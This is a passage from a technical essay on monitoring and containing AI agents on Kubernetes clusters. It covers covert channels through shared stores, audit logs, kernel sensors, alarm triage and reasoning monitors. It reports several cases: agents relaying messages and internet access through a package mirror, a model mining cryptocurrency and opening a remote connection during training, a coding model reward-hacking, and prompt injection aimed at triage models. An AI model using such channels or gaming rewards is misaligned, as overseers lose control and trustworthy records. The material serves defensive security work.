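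Even without an intruder, there is another gap for programs that run directly on a node. CNCF's *Securing the node* (2025) notes that native network policies don't apply to their traffic, such as remote logins and the kubelet's connections. Cilium has a host firewall for this traffic, but root on the node could disable that too.

### Indirect reach

The agents in the mirror example have no permission to connect to the internet, but the mirror does, because it downloads packages it does not yet have. If an agent can make the mirror send a request of the agent's choosing, the agent has reached the internet indirectly.

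A graph makes such routes easier to find. Each job, service or outside network is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first may open a connection to the second. One point can reach another if a chain of arrows leads there. Reachability is therefore transitive, meaning that if A can reach B and B can reach C, then A can reach C.

For example, a job's network rules might allow only three connections: from agent A to a mirror, from agent B to the same mirror, and from the mirror to the internet.

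| From | To agent A | To agent B | To the mirror | To the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | – | No | Directly | Through the mirror |
| Agent B | No | – | Directly | Through the mirror |
| Mirror | No | No | – | Directly |
| Internet | No | No | No | – |

Three permitted connections thus produce five reachable pairs. If the operator removes agent A's access to the mirror, agent B can still reach the internet. If the operator removes the mirror's access to the internet, neither agent can reach the internet, but both can still install the packages already on the mirror. The most effective restriction may therefore be on a service that isn't named in any policy for the agents.

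This calculation gives the worst case. A mirror passes on only certain requests, and a job can send arbitrary traffic through it only by exploiting a flaw or taking it over. Operators can mark each arrow out of a service to show whether the service relays requests by design or would do so only if compromised. But even a normal request can carry a little data out. When a mirror lacks a package, it requests the package by name from a public server, and a 64-character name can hold an encryption key.

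The Kubernetes documentation lists reachability tools among the features NetworkPolicy lacks, so an operator has to build the graph of what can reach what from other sources. The policies show only some of the connections, and others come from cloud permissions, private links to other networks and credentials stored in the services themselves.

### Shared stores as channels between jobs

The "No" in the table for traffic between the two agents applies only to direct connections. If both agents can write files to the mirror and read each other's, agent A can leave a message there for agent B to read later. A record of network connections would show only two jobs using an approved service.

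To find these channels, the operator needs a second graph that shows how data can move. It has an arrow from each job to every store the job can write to, and from each store to every job that can read it. The graph then connects an agent that can write to a store with any agent that can read from it. If two agents can both read from and write to the same store, they can exchange messages.

Nearly any shared store can serve this purpose, including a dataset folder, a build cache or a database of experiment results. The jobs do not need permission to read each other's files. If the store refuses to create a file because one with that name already exists, the refusal gives the second job information about the first. Similarly, if a cache saves each package on first request, a later job can infer from the faster response that someone has already requested it.

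Such a channel can also combine the permissions of the jobs that use it. Suppose agent B has approved web access and agent A has none. If they share a writable store, A can ask B to fetch a page and leave the contents there. A's network policy has not changed, but its effective access now depends on B's. Agents taking the same test could also exchange answers, which would make their scores meaningless. According to OpenAI, agents in its research cluster used a package service both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, as a later section describes.

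### Giving agents packages and data

An operator could avoid most of these problems by disconnecting every agent, but a coding agent without packages or a research agent without data can't do much useful work. Four common arrangements give up different amounts of convenience:

| Arrangement | Main cost | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only snapshot of packages and data | Contents become outdated, and rare packages are missing | Harmful packages in the snapshot, and flaws in the server that supplies it |
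| Separate credentials for each job | A system to issue and revoke them | The service's own internet access, and flaws that bypass its permissions |
| Reviewed fetches | Delays and reviewers' time | Data hidden in requests, and reviewers' mistakes |
| Full disconnection | Someone must supply everything in advance | Harmful output, and attacks on the node |

Jobs cannot write to a read-only snapshot, and the server that supplies it needs no internet connection. The operator can also replace the server by attaching the snapshot to each pod as a read-only volume, which leaves no network service for a job to attack. However, somebody has to refresh the snapshot, and until they do, the agents work without the latest security fixes.

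Separate credentials let the store give each job a folder that other jobs cannot read. They also make the store's records more useful, since with a shared credential every request appears to come from the same user. They are a useful addition to the other arrangements but a poor substitute for them, because they do not close the route to the internet, and the separate folders offer no protection if a flaw in the service lets a job bypass its permissions.

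In a reviewed fetch, the job asks for a file and a separate system downloads it after a person or program approves the request. If 200 agents each request five files a day and a person spends three minutes on each request, the reviews take 50 hours a day. If a program approves the 90% of requests that match earlier decisions, the remaining reviews take five hours a day. Reviewers should see the exact address the system will contact, because a hijacked agent could put stolen data in it.

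Full disconnection makes most sense for short tasks with known inputs and for dangerous tests, such as those that measure a model's hacking skills. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking external egress from sandboxes that run generated code, and requiring an inspecting proxy and human approval for tasks that need the internet. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for workflows that need it.

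For ordinary coding agents, I would start with a read-only snapshot and use reviewed fetches for anything missing. These jobs mostly install the same well-known packages, so the snapshot should cover most of what they need.

An agent also needs to reach its model. If another company hosts the model, everything in the agent's prompt, including any secret the agent has read, leaves the cluster through a connection the operator has to allow. Running the model on the same cluster keeps that data inside, but the model server is then another service that many jobs share. The operator has to check what the server can reach and what it stores between requests.

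## What the cluster records about a job

To find out what a job did, an operator has to combine several kinds of records, because each covers only part of the job's activity. The API server can log requests to the cluster, sensors in a node's kernel can report what programs do on that node, and the network and GPUs supply measurements. The operator has to turn on some of these sources before the job starts.

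### The audit log

According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, an operator controls the API server's audit log with a policy file, and without that file the server logs nothing. The file contains a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request sets one of four levels of detail:

- None produces no entry.
- Metadata covers who made the request, when, and which action and object it concerned.
- Request adds the contents of the request, such as a new pod's specification.
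- RequestResponse also adds the contents of the API server's reply.

At the more detailed logging levels, an entry about a secret could contain the password itself, so Kubernetes' sample policy logs secrets only at the Metadata level.

The API server can write entries at several stages of a request. RequestReceived marks the request's arrival, and ResponseComplete marks the end of the reply. ResponseStarted applies only to long-running requests, such as those a controller uses to follow changes, and Panic marks a crash in the server's code. The sample policy leaves out RequestReceived, which roughly halves the number of entries for ordinary requests.

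### Reading one entry

Suppose a coding agent in a pod called coder-7 creates a second pod to test its work. At the Metadata level, the entry might look like this, with a few fields left out:

```
{
  "level": "Metadata",
  "auditID": "8d0b6c1e-4f7a-4c55-9a51-2e6f0d7c9b13",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/agents/pods",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {
    "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:coder",
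    "extra": {"authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name": ["coder-7"]}
  },
  "sourceIPs": ["10.4.2.17"],
  "userAgent": "python-client",
  "objectRef": {"resource": "pods", "namespace": "agents", "name": "test-31"},
  "responseStatus": {"code": 201},
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-05T14:02:10.118204Z",
  "stageTimestamp": "2026-10-05T14:02:10.131957Z",
  "annotations": {"authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow"}
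}
```

The level shows how much detail the entry holds, and the stage shows how far the request had got when the server wrote it. The audit ID is unique to the request, so entries from different stages of one request share it. The URI and verb give the action. The user is the service account "coder", and the extra field names the pod that held the token. The object is the new pod, test-31. Code 201 means the API server created the pod, and the two timestamps show this took about 14 milliseconds. The authorisation step added the annotation, and admission policies can add annotations too.

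An investigator can trust some fields more than others. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client supplies the user agent, so a hostile program can claim to be anything. The client can also falsify every source address except the last.

At the higher levels, the request body is what the agent submitted, before admission policies changed it. If a policy added the gVisor runtime to test-31, only the response body would show it. The response body also contains the unique identifier that the API server gave the new pod.

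The audit log would not show test-31 reading a dataset or sending a file to a website, because a running program's own activity bypasses the API server. When someone opens a shell in a running pod, the log shows who opened it but not what they typed.

### Container output and cluster events

Whatever a program prints goes to a file on its node. The container runtime adds the time to each line and notes whether it was ordinary output or an error message. If an agent's harness prints its prompts and commands, this file may be the cluster's only record of why the agent did something. But the file contains only what the program prints, so an intruder who controls the program can make it print false lines or nothing.

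By default, the kubelet keeps roughly 50 megabytes of output per container, so a job that prints a lot can lose its earlier lines. The logs are lost after Kubernetes removes the pod, unless the operator has copied them elsewhere.

Cluster events are short notices that the scheduler, the kubelets and other controllers write about objects. Each event includes the object's name, a reason such as a failed image download, a message, and often a count of repetitions. Events can show why a pod never started or why a container restarted, but not what a healthy container is doing. The API server deletes events after an hour by default, so an investigator who looks the next morning will find them only if someone exported them.

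### Sensors in the kernel

An operator can see what programs do inside a pod by installing a sensor that uses eBPF, the technique Nirmata's extension uses to attach small programs to the kernel. Before such a program runs, the kernel's verifier checks, among other things, that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. A kernel module, the older way to extend the kernel, gets no such check, and a bug in one can crash the machine.

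Falco, an open-source security tool, normally uses eBPF to watch system calls. When a job's Python program opens a file, the kernel runs Falco's eBPF program, which copies details of the call into a buffer. An ordinary Falco process on the node then reads the buffer. The details are mostly numbers, such as process IDs. Douglas (2025) explains that Falco's libraries keep a copy of the operating system's state and use it to add the names of programs, files and users. Falco then compares the result with its detection rules and reports any matches.

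Tetragon, which belongs to the Cilium project, does more of its filtering inside the kernel. In its basic configuration it records when processes start and exit, and the operator adds policies for files and network connections. The documentation for Tetragon includes a sample entry for a process that ran curl, a program for downloading web pages. The entry contains:

- the program's path, its arguments, its user number and its start time;
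- the pod's name, namespace and labels;
- the container's identifier and the exact digest of its image;
- the parent process, in this case a shell, and the name of the node.

The two projects disagree about where to filter events. Tetragon's developers argue that filtering in the kernel greatly reduces overhead, because uninteresting events never leave it. The Falco project replies that a kernel filter slows down the program it monitors and has only the raw arguments of a call, so it cannot easily relate one event to another. Simple filters, such as one for a particular file, work well in the kernel, but a rule that depends on a sequence of events is easier to apply outside it.

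Falco's documentation gives an example of a busy machine where the eBPF programs took about 0.2 microseconds at the start of each system call and another 0.2 at the end. At that rate, a job making 100,000 calls a second would lose about 4% of one processor's time to them. Most training jobs make far fewer calls.

These sensors do not record everything that happens in a pod either. A Python program can decode a stolen file in its own memory without making a system call that reveals the decoding. A sensor can show that a program sent encrypted data, but not what the data was.

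### Network flow records

A flow record summarises the traffic between two addresses over a short period. The network plugin or the cloud provider produces it. A record typically includes the addresses, ports, protocol, start and end times, amount of data, and whether a rule allowed or blocked the traffic. A plugin such as Cilium can add pod names and labels, which a cloud provider's records usually lack.

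Flow records contain no content, so a model download and a data theft of the same size look alike. They also show only direct connections. If an agent reaches the internet through a package mirror, one record shows the agent contacting the mirror and another shows the mirror contacting a website, but neither record links the two connections. An investigator can look for that link in the mirror's request log.

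Tetragon can identify the program that opened a connection, which a flow record from the cloud provider does not. One line of a sample in its documentation contains the pod, the path of the curl program, and the addresses and ports at both ends.

### GPU measurements

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads measurements from the GPUs on a node, including memory use, power draw, temperature, errors and traffic between GPUs. A companion program publishes them for a monitoring system to collect, typically about every 30 seconds, and can add the name of the pod that holds each GPU. Each measurement contains only a number, a time and labels such as the pod name.

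GPU utilisation, the most commonly quoted figure, is easy to misread. It measures the share of time in which the GPU was running any work, so a job that continuously uses a small part of the chip can score 100%. On many GPU models, DCGM also provides more detailed measurements of the chip's individual units. None of these measurements identifies the AI model or data in use, though patterns in them can suggest what kind of job is running, as a later section explains.

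When several pods take turns on one GPU, most of these measurements cover the whole card, so the operator cannot reliably divide them among the pods.

### Tracing entries to one job

An investigator who finds one suspicious entry needs to connect it to the others. Suppose test-31 has a GPU and a flow record shows it sending an unusual amount of data to an outside address. The relevant records might be:

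| Time | Source | Content | Link to the other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Audit log | coder-7 creates test-31 | Pod name and unique identifier |
| 14:02:11 | Audit log | The scheduler binds test-31 to node gpu-112 | Pod name and node |
| 14:02:14 | Tetragon | Python starts in test-31 | Pod name and container identifier |
| 14:05:40 | Tetragon | Python connects from 10.4.7.9 to 203.0.113.20 | Pod name and addresses |
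| 14:05–14:06 | Flow record | 10.4.7.9 sends 2.1 GB to 203.0.113.20 | Addresses and time |
| 14:02–14:10 | DCGM | The GPU held by test-31 is idle | Pod name and node |

Together, these entries show that a pod created from coder-7 uploaded 2.1 gigabytes and never used its GPU. They don't show what it uploaded.

The pod's unique identifier is the most reliable link, because Kubernetes never reuses it. A later pod can have the same name or network address as an earlier one, so an investigator has to match these by time as well, which requires accurate clocks on every node. Tetragon's sample entry contains no unique pod identifier, but its container identifier also appears in the pod's status, so the investigator can use it to find the pod's full record. Labels help group jobs by team or project, but they are weak evidence of who owns a pod because its creator normally chooses them.

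A trace identifier is useful when a task passes through several programs. The first program generates a random value, and each program logs it and passes it to the next. Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace linking the original request, the model calls, the tool calls, any human approvals and the resulting changes in the cluster. But the standard audit entry has no field for a trace identifier, so an operator would have to add it as an annotation or match the entries by account and time. A gateway outside the agent's control should assign the identifier, since a hijacked agent could otherwise attach its actions to someone else's trace.

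### Shared credentials

Suppose 40 agents use the same service account and one of them reads a secret it has no reason to read. If each pod has its own short-lived token, the audit entry identifies the pod, as in the sample above. If the operator has instead copied one long-lived token to all 40, the entry identifies only the account. The source address might still identify the pod, but not if the agents connect through a shared proxy. In that case, the operator can't tell which agent read the secret and may have to stop all 40.

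A stolen token causes a different error, because the audit entry names the pod that the token came from. A request from an address that doesn't belong to that pod is a clue, but an intruder working inside the pod leaves no mismatch. Elastic, a security company, says in its analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face that commands from hijacked code may look like the activity of a legitimate service account. It recommends combining records of file and process activity on the node with the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud provider. The node's records might show a strange process reading the token shortly before the audit logs show the account listing secrets.

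Tool servers also make it harder to identify which agent is behind a request, because the API server receives only the tool server's account. Kubernetes partly solves this with impersonation, in which one account makes a request on behalf of another and the audit entry records both. Podala Narasimha recommends it for agents that act for employees, so that the log identifies the agent and the employee. But in his architecture the requests come from tool servers, so the entry would name the tool server and the employee, and an investigator would need the gateway's log to find the agent.

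### Lost events

Sensors can lose events when a node is busy. Falco's buffers have a fixed size, and when one is full, the kernel discards new events instead of waiting for Falco to catch up. Falco also processes its main stream of events on a single thread, so adding processors to the node doesn't help it keep up.

Falco's users report that fewer than about 1,000 events a second per processor usually cause no trouble and that more than 3,000 are likely to be harder to handle, though the project advises caution with these figures. The busy machine mentioned above had 96 processors and about 93,000 events a second, or 970 per processor, and lost none. Another machine produced more than 164,000 a second per processor. The project considers a loss of 1% to 2% acceptable on a few busy servers. That may be fine for detecting a noisy intrusion, but a lost event could be the one that recorded a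 job opening a credential.

Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* explains that after losing an event, Falco may also have incorrect information about the running processes and containers, which can affect how any rule that depends on it handles later events. Falco counts its losses every second, so the operator knows when the record is incomplete. A sudden rise in losses deserves attention because a hostile job could create a flood of events to hide a single action.

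The audit log can lose entries too. If the API server sends them to an outside service, by default it buffers up to 10,000 entries and sends an average of at most 10 batches a second of up to 400 entries each, or 4,000 entries a second. Google's 130,000-node test created as many as 1,000 pods a second, and each new pod causes several requests. If one API server produced 5,000 entries a second, the buffer would fill in about 10 seconds and the server would start dropping entries.

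When the API server writes the log to a file, it normally waits for each write before it answers the request. Waiting prevents that kind of loss but makes requests depend on disk speed. In a stricter mode, the server rejects any request whose arrival it cannot log. An operator who wants this guarantee has to keep the RequestReceived stage, which the sample policy leaves out.

### What sandboxes hide from sensors

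gVisor's Sentry handles a job's system calls, so a sensor in the node's kernel detects only the calls that the Sentry itself makes. InfoQ (2022) reported that engineers from Google and Sysdig, the company that created Falco, solved this problem by connecting Falco to gVisor's own monitoring.

Falco's *v0.44.0* (2026), released in May, dropped support for gVisor. The preceding version had announced the plan, on the grounds that few people seemed to use the feature and that gVisor did not supply all the information Falco needed. An operator who moves agents into gVisor and keeps Falco up to date can therefore no longer use Falco to monitor the agents' system calls. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, gVisor can still stream these calls to a monitoring process outside the sandbox, and many sandboxes can share that process, but the operator needs other software to receive and interpret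 the stream.

A sensor on the node cannot monitor activity inside a Kata pod either, and if the node has passed a GPU through to the virtual machine, DCGM on the node normally can't read that GPU. The audit log and the flow records still work, because requests to the API server and network traffic have to leave the virtual machine.

### Protecting the records

If a job takes over the kernel it shares with a sensor, it can stop the sensor, feed it false events or delete records stored on the node. The operator can limit the damage by sending each record within seconds to another system, where the job cannot reach it. A regular signal from each sensor helps the operator notice when one has stopped reporting.

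The storage should be in a separate cloud account or on machines outside the cluster. The program that sends records needs permission to add them but not to change or delete them. Some storage services can lock a record until a set date, so even an administrator cannot delete it early. On managed Kubernetes, the provider can send the audit log to its own logging service, which ordinary jobs cannot reach. Someone with a stolen cloud credential that has too many permissions could still shorten the retention period or turn off logging.

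Operators can make changes to stored records detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), record n )

If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file could recompute every fingerprint, so the operator should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. The chain protects records only from the moment they enter it, so it can't reveal an event that a disabled sensor never recorded.

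Sensors can also fail without an attack. A change in the container runtime on newly upgraded nodes could crash a Falco plugin, which would have put every Falco pod on those nodes into a crash loop. Falco 0.44.0 fixed the fault. An operator should test sensors as well as jobs with each node upgrade.

### A day of records

Storage costs limit how much an operator can keep. The figures below are for a cluster of 500 nodes, each with 96 processors and 8 GPUs. The audit figure uses an example from the Kubernetes documentation, in which 100 requests a second produce 200 entries a second. The other rates and all the sizes are assumptions, and real clusters vary widely.

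| Source | Assumed rate | Size of each entry | Daily volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | 200 entries a second | 2 KB | 35 GB |
| Process and connection events | 10 a second per node | 2 KB | 864 GB |
| Flow records | 50 a second per node | 200 bytes | 432 GB |
| Container output | 10 KB a second per node | – | 432 GB |
| GPU measurements | 40 per GPU every 30 seconds | 16 bytes | 7 GB |

The total is about 1.8 terabytes a day, or roughly 160 terabytes over 90 days before compression. The audit log makes up only 2% of that, so the operator can keep it much longer than the rest without using much more storage.

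Keeping every system call is impractical. If each node produced 93,000 events a second, like the machine in Falco's documentation, the cluster would generate about 4 trillion events a day, or about 800 terabytes at 200 bytes each. Falco can instead save a full recording of system calls only when a rule matches, and the operator can cap the size of each recording. But the recording may begin too late to show how an intrusion started.

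### When monitoring takes down the cluster

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service at OpenAI caused an outage of more than four hours across all the company's services. OpenAI describes the incident in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Engineers had deployed the service across hundreds of Kubernetes clusters to collect detailed measurements of the clusters' control planes. Its configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources on larger clusters.

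The total load therefore grew much faster than the number of nodes. If each of n nodes sends a request that creates load proportional to n, the total load is proportional to n². A cluster with 5,000 nodes would have 10,000 times the load of a test cluster with 50. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster and found no problem. Before the deployment, its engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

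The API servers in most of the large clusters became overloaded. Running jobs can normally continue without the control plane for a while, but the Kubernetes DNS that OpenAI's services used to find each other depended on the API servers. Stored DNS answers kept the services working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the deployment continued.

OpenAI's alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They had to remove the monitoring service, but doing so required the same API servers that the service had overloaded. They reduced the size of clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface and added capacity to the API servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

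An overseer who relied on the API server to stop a dangerous job would also have been locked out. OpenAI said it would build an emergency route to the API servers, roll out changes in stages while monitoring the control plane's health, and make running services less dependent on it.

The same risk applies to security sensors, which run on every node and often request the names and labels of pods from the API server. If each sensor tracks every pod in the cluster, the load again grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size. Operators can avoid this by having each sensor request information only about the pods on its own node, or by having a central service collect the information once and distribute it.

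## Turning records into alarms

Nobody can read terabytes of records a day, so an operator needs software that picks out the few entries worth a person's attention. There are four main methods, and many operators combine them.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Single events or short sequences | An alarm that names the rule | Misses anything nobody wrote a rule for | Staff time for rules and exceptions |
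| Learned baselines | Records of normal work | A score for how unusual new activity is | Flags harmless novelty | Collecting clean data and retraining |
| Language-model triage | Alarms and the records around them | A ranking and a summary | Dismisses a real attack | Model use for each alarm |
| Reasoning monitors | An agent's stated reasoning, tool calls and their results | A judgement on the agent's conduct | Misses misconduct that the reasoning doesn't reveal | Model use for nearly everything the agent writes |

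### Fixed rules

A rule describes an event that should not happen, such as a model server starting a shell. When a tool like Falco detects a matching event, its alarm includes the rule's name, so the person who receives it knows why it went off.

Elastic recommends rules to detect four outcomes on machines that process AI data: a server program starts a shell or a download tool, a process collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, or a new program contacts an unusual destination. Elastic advises operators to keep these rules on even for approved agents. An operator who exempts everything an approved agent does would also exempt an intruder who takes over that agent.

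Checking rules takes little computing power. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that checked agents' operations against 25 rules on a three-node Kubernetes cluster. The prototype typically detected a violation 8.4 milliseconds after the operation ended, and acted on it after 127 milliseconds.

Rules work well against cryptocurrency mining, the established form of resource misuse on AI clusters. Intruders have repeatedly mined on clusters running Ray or Kubeflow (an open-source toolkit for machine learning on Kubernetes) that their owners had left open to the internet. Mining is easy to recognise because it usually involves known programs, connections to known mining services and constantly busy processors. An intruder who used the same GPUs to run a language model would be much harder to catch with rules, because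 the cluster is meant to run models.

### Learned baselines

A baseline detector collects records of normal activity and then scores how far new activity departs from them. It can flag an attack that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new version of a library.

Podala Narasimha suggests using the audit log to build a baseline for each agent's account. A detector would raise an alarm when the account makes a new kind of request, enters a new namespace or calls the API server at an abnormal rate. He also recommends watching for a sudden rise in requests that the tool gateway refuses, which he considers a strong sign of a prompt injection in progress.

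*Skynet* (2026) applies the idea to whole workflows. It turns the record of a multi-agent task into a graph of the steps and their dependencies, and learns from harmless workflows what such graphs normally look like. On three public benchmarks, it caught a large share of the attacks and faults while wrongly flagging less than 1% of harmless workflows. It took about 0.08 seconds per workflow, so checking 100,000 would take a little over two hours of computing.

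### Why most alarms are false

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces a great many false alarms on a large cluster. Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 pods a day and 10 of them misbehave. A detector that catches 95% of misbehaving pods raises 9 or 10 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990 pods, it raises about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

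9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%

The table compares this detector with one that has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, assuming that a person spends ten minutes on each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 or 10 | About 10 | 49% | 3 hours |

Reviewing the first detector's alarms would take about 20 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before they found a real one. Improving its detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only one true alarm every two days. Reducing false alarms would help far more. But even with the second detector, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false if only one pod a day misbehaved.

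A rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to prove. If a detector raises no false alarms in 60 harmless runs, its real rate could still be as high as 5%. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. Few published tests of agent monitors use nearly that many runs.

The arithmetic counts pods separately, but the pods of one training run do nearly the same thing. A harmless change to a run with 1,000 pods could set off 1,000 alarms at once, so operators should group alarms by job before anyone reviews them.

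### Why agents are hard to baseline

An agent may fix one bug by editing a line and the next by writing a test program and installing three packages, so its normal work follows no narrow pattern. A hijacked agent also keeps its valid credentials and usual tools. Help Net Security's *Tigera introduces unified control plane for Kubernetes-based AI agent security* makes the same point about credentials. It announces a commercial product that checks every call an agent makes to tools, models and other agents, but it includes no test results.

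*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) measured the problem for one kind of misconduct, harmful changes to the files where an agent keeps its memory and settings. The experiment included 55 attacks and 60 harmless runs.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falco with rules chosen in advance | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE, a learned baseline of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |

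STIDE learns which sequences of six system calls occur in normal runs and flags any others. It caught every attack, but only because it flagged almost everything. Falco's false alarms all came from runs where the agent had a legitimate reason to change its own files. These rates would not apply to every cluster, since such changes are rarer in some workloads. The 60 harmless runs also came from only 20 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 60 unrelated runs would be.

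Using a separate baseline for each type of work slightly reduced false alarms. A detector based on the size and timing of changes flagged 10 harmless runs with a single baseline for all agents and 7 with separate baselines. However, it could evaluate only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the others did not produce the kind of event it measured.

Operators can make agents more predictable by restricting them. If a network policy lets an agent reach only a package mirror, any attempt to connect elsewhere stands out, whatever the agent is working on. The attempt may still be innocent, for example if a package's installer tries to download a file from its developer's website.

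### Language models that triage alarms

A language model can triage the alarms that rules and baselines raise. It receives each alarm with the surrounding records, rates the alarm's severity, and links it to other alarms that may belong to the same attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this method with first detecting the intrusion of July 2026. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reports that this took hours instead of days.

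That is good evidence that triage can find a real attack, but Hugging Face did not publish the number of false alarms or the cost. Elastic sells a similar feature and demonstrated it on a replay of the same intrusion, using mock data.

In the example above, a triage model that dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones would cut the first detector's daily alarms from about 1,000 to 19, of which 9 would be real. This assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both could flag an unusual but legitimate task or miss a careful attack.

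Triage is practical mainly because the earlier stages discard so much data. If the model reads 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each of 1,000 alarms a day, it reads 5 million tokens daily. Reading 50,000 tokens of records for each of the 100,000 pods would bring the total to 5 billion.

Triage models are also vulnerable to prompt injection through the records. A log line containing the text "this is an authorised security test" might cause the model to dismiss an alarm. Operators can limit the damage by letting the model rank alarms but not delete them, and by having people check a sample of the lowest-ranked alarms.

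During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Other operators would be wise to test such a model before they need it.

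### Connecting events to intent

A kernel sensor can report that an agent's Python program changed a file, but not whether anyone wanted the change. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* compared 21 attacks with 21 matching harmless runs. The records identified the changed file and the responsible agent in all 42 cases, so this information did not distinguish the attacks from legitimate work.

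Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to close this gap by combining system events with the agent's conversation with its model. Their tool uses eBPF to copy the text of that conversation just before the agent's program encrypts it and just after the program decrypts the reply. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and its network connections. It then looks for three kinds of link between a reply from the model and an event:

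- the process that caused the event descends from the agent's process;
- the event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply;
- a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, so their results don't show how often the tool would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

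AgentSight can lose track of delayed effects. An agent might leave behind a script that the machine's scheduler runs an hour later, after the agent has finished. The script's process does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside the time limit. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label in the kernel. The label passes to any process the agent starts and any file it writes, and from a file to any process that later opens or runs it. In a test of this scenario, AgentLoupe traced the script's network connection back to the request that had caused it.

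Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a file that many programs read, those programs could all inherit the label, even though most of their activity would have little to do with the agent. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each new request to limit this, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

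A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one, because an operator might stop the wrong agent and leave the one responsible running. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) therefore links a command to a process only if exactly one process in the records fits. If two agents run the same command at about the same time, it leaves the link blank. It can still be wrong when the records are incomplete, because the only recorded process that fits may not be the right one. Its portable version also increases running time by a median of 62% to 409%, depending on the task, so a ten-minute job would take between 16 and 51 minutes.

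These tools record complete prompts, which may contain passwords or personal data, so the operator has to protect their output at least as carefully as the agent's own files. They also run on the same machine as the agent's program. For an agent in a Kata pod, this means they run inside the virtual machine, where any monitor is at risk of being tampered with.

### What alarms found during AI training

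Alibaba researchers had to connect events to intent by hand. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they trained ROME, a model for agent tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times in several training runs. The researchers compared the alarm times with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, although none of its tasks included instructions to do either.

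The firewall's rules were not designed to detect a misbehaving model, but they worked because they flagged traffic regardless of its cause. They also ran outside the job, where the model could not reach them. The rules alone could not distinguish ROME from the intruders who hijack Ray clusters, so the team also needed the training records. The paper's account is self-reported and does not give the number of episodes. Its description of the mining as a side effect of training is an interpretation, since the records show what the model did more clearly than why.

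The Agent Lightning project used AI agents to review its training records and pod logs, and found that a coding model was cheating. The team was training the model to fix bugs that others had deliberately added to existing software. Instead of working out the fix, the model sometimes retrieved the original source code from the software's version history or downloaded it from the internet. This is called reward hacking, because the model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended.

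Programmers use these commands every day, so a general rule against them would have flagged a lot of honest work. The reviewing agents had the advantage of knowing the task. He and his colleagues then hid the version history and used a Kubernetes network policy to block all but a few approved services. They give no figures for how much cheating the agents missed or how often they wrongly accused the model.

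### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads this text along with the agent's tool calls and their results. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An agent that downloads a file may be doing research or looking for the answers to a test, and its reasoning often shows which.

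OpenAI uses such a monitor for its internal coding agents. AiNews reports that the monitor has reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and flags problems within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK adds that people see only the conversations it flags, and that less than 0.1% of the traffic escapes monitoring. At that volume, 0.1% could still be thousands of runs.

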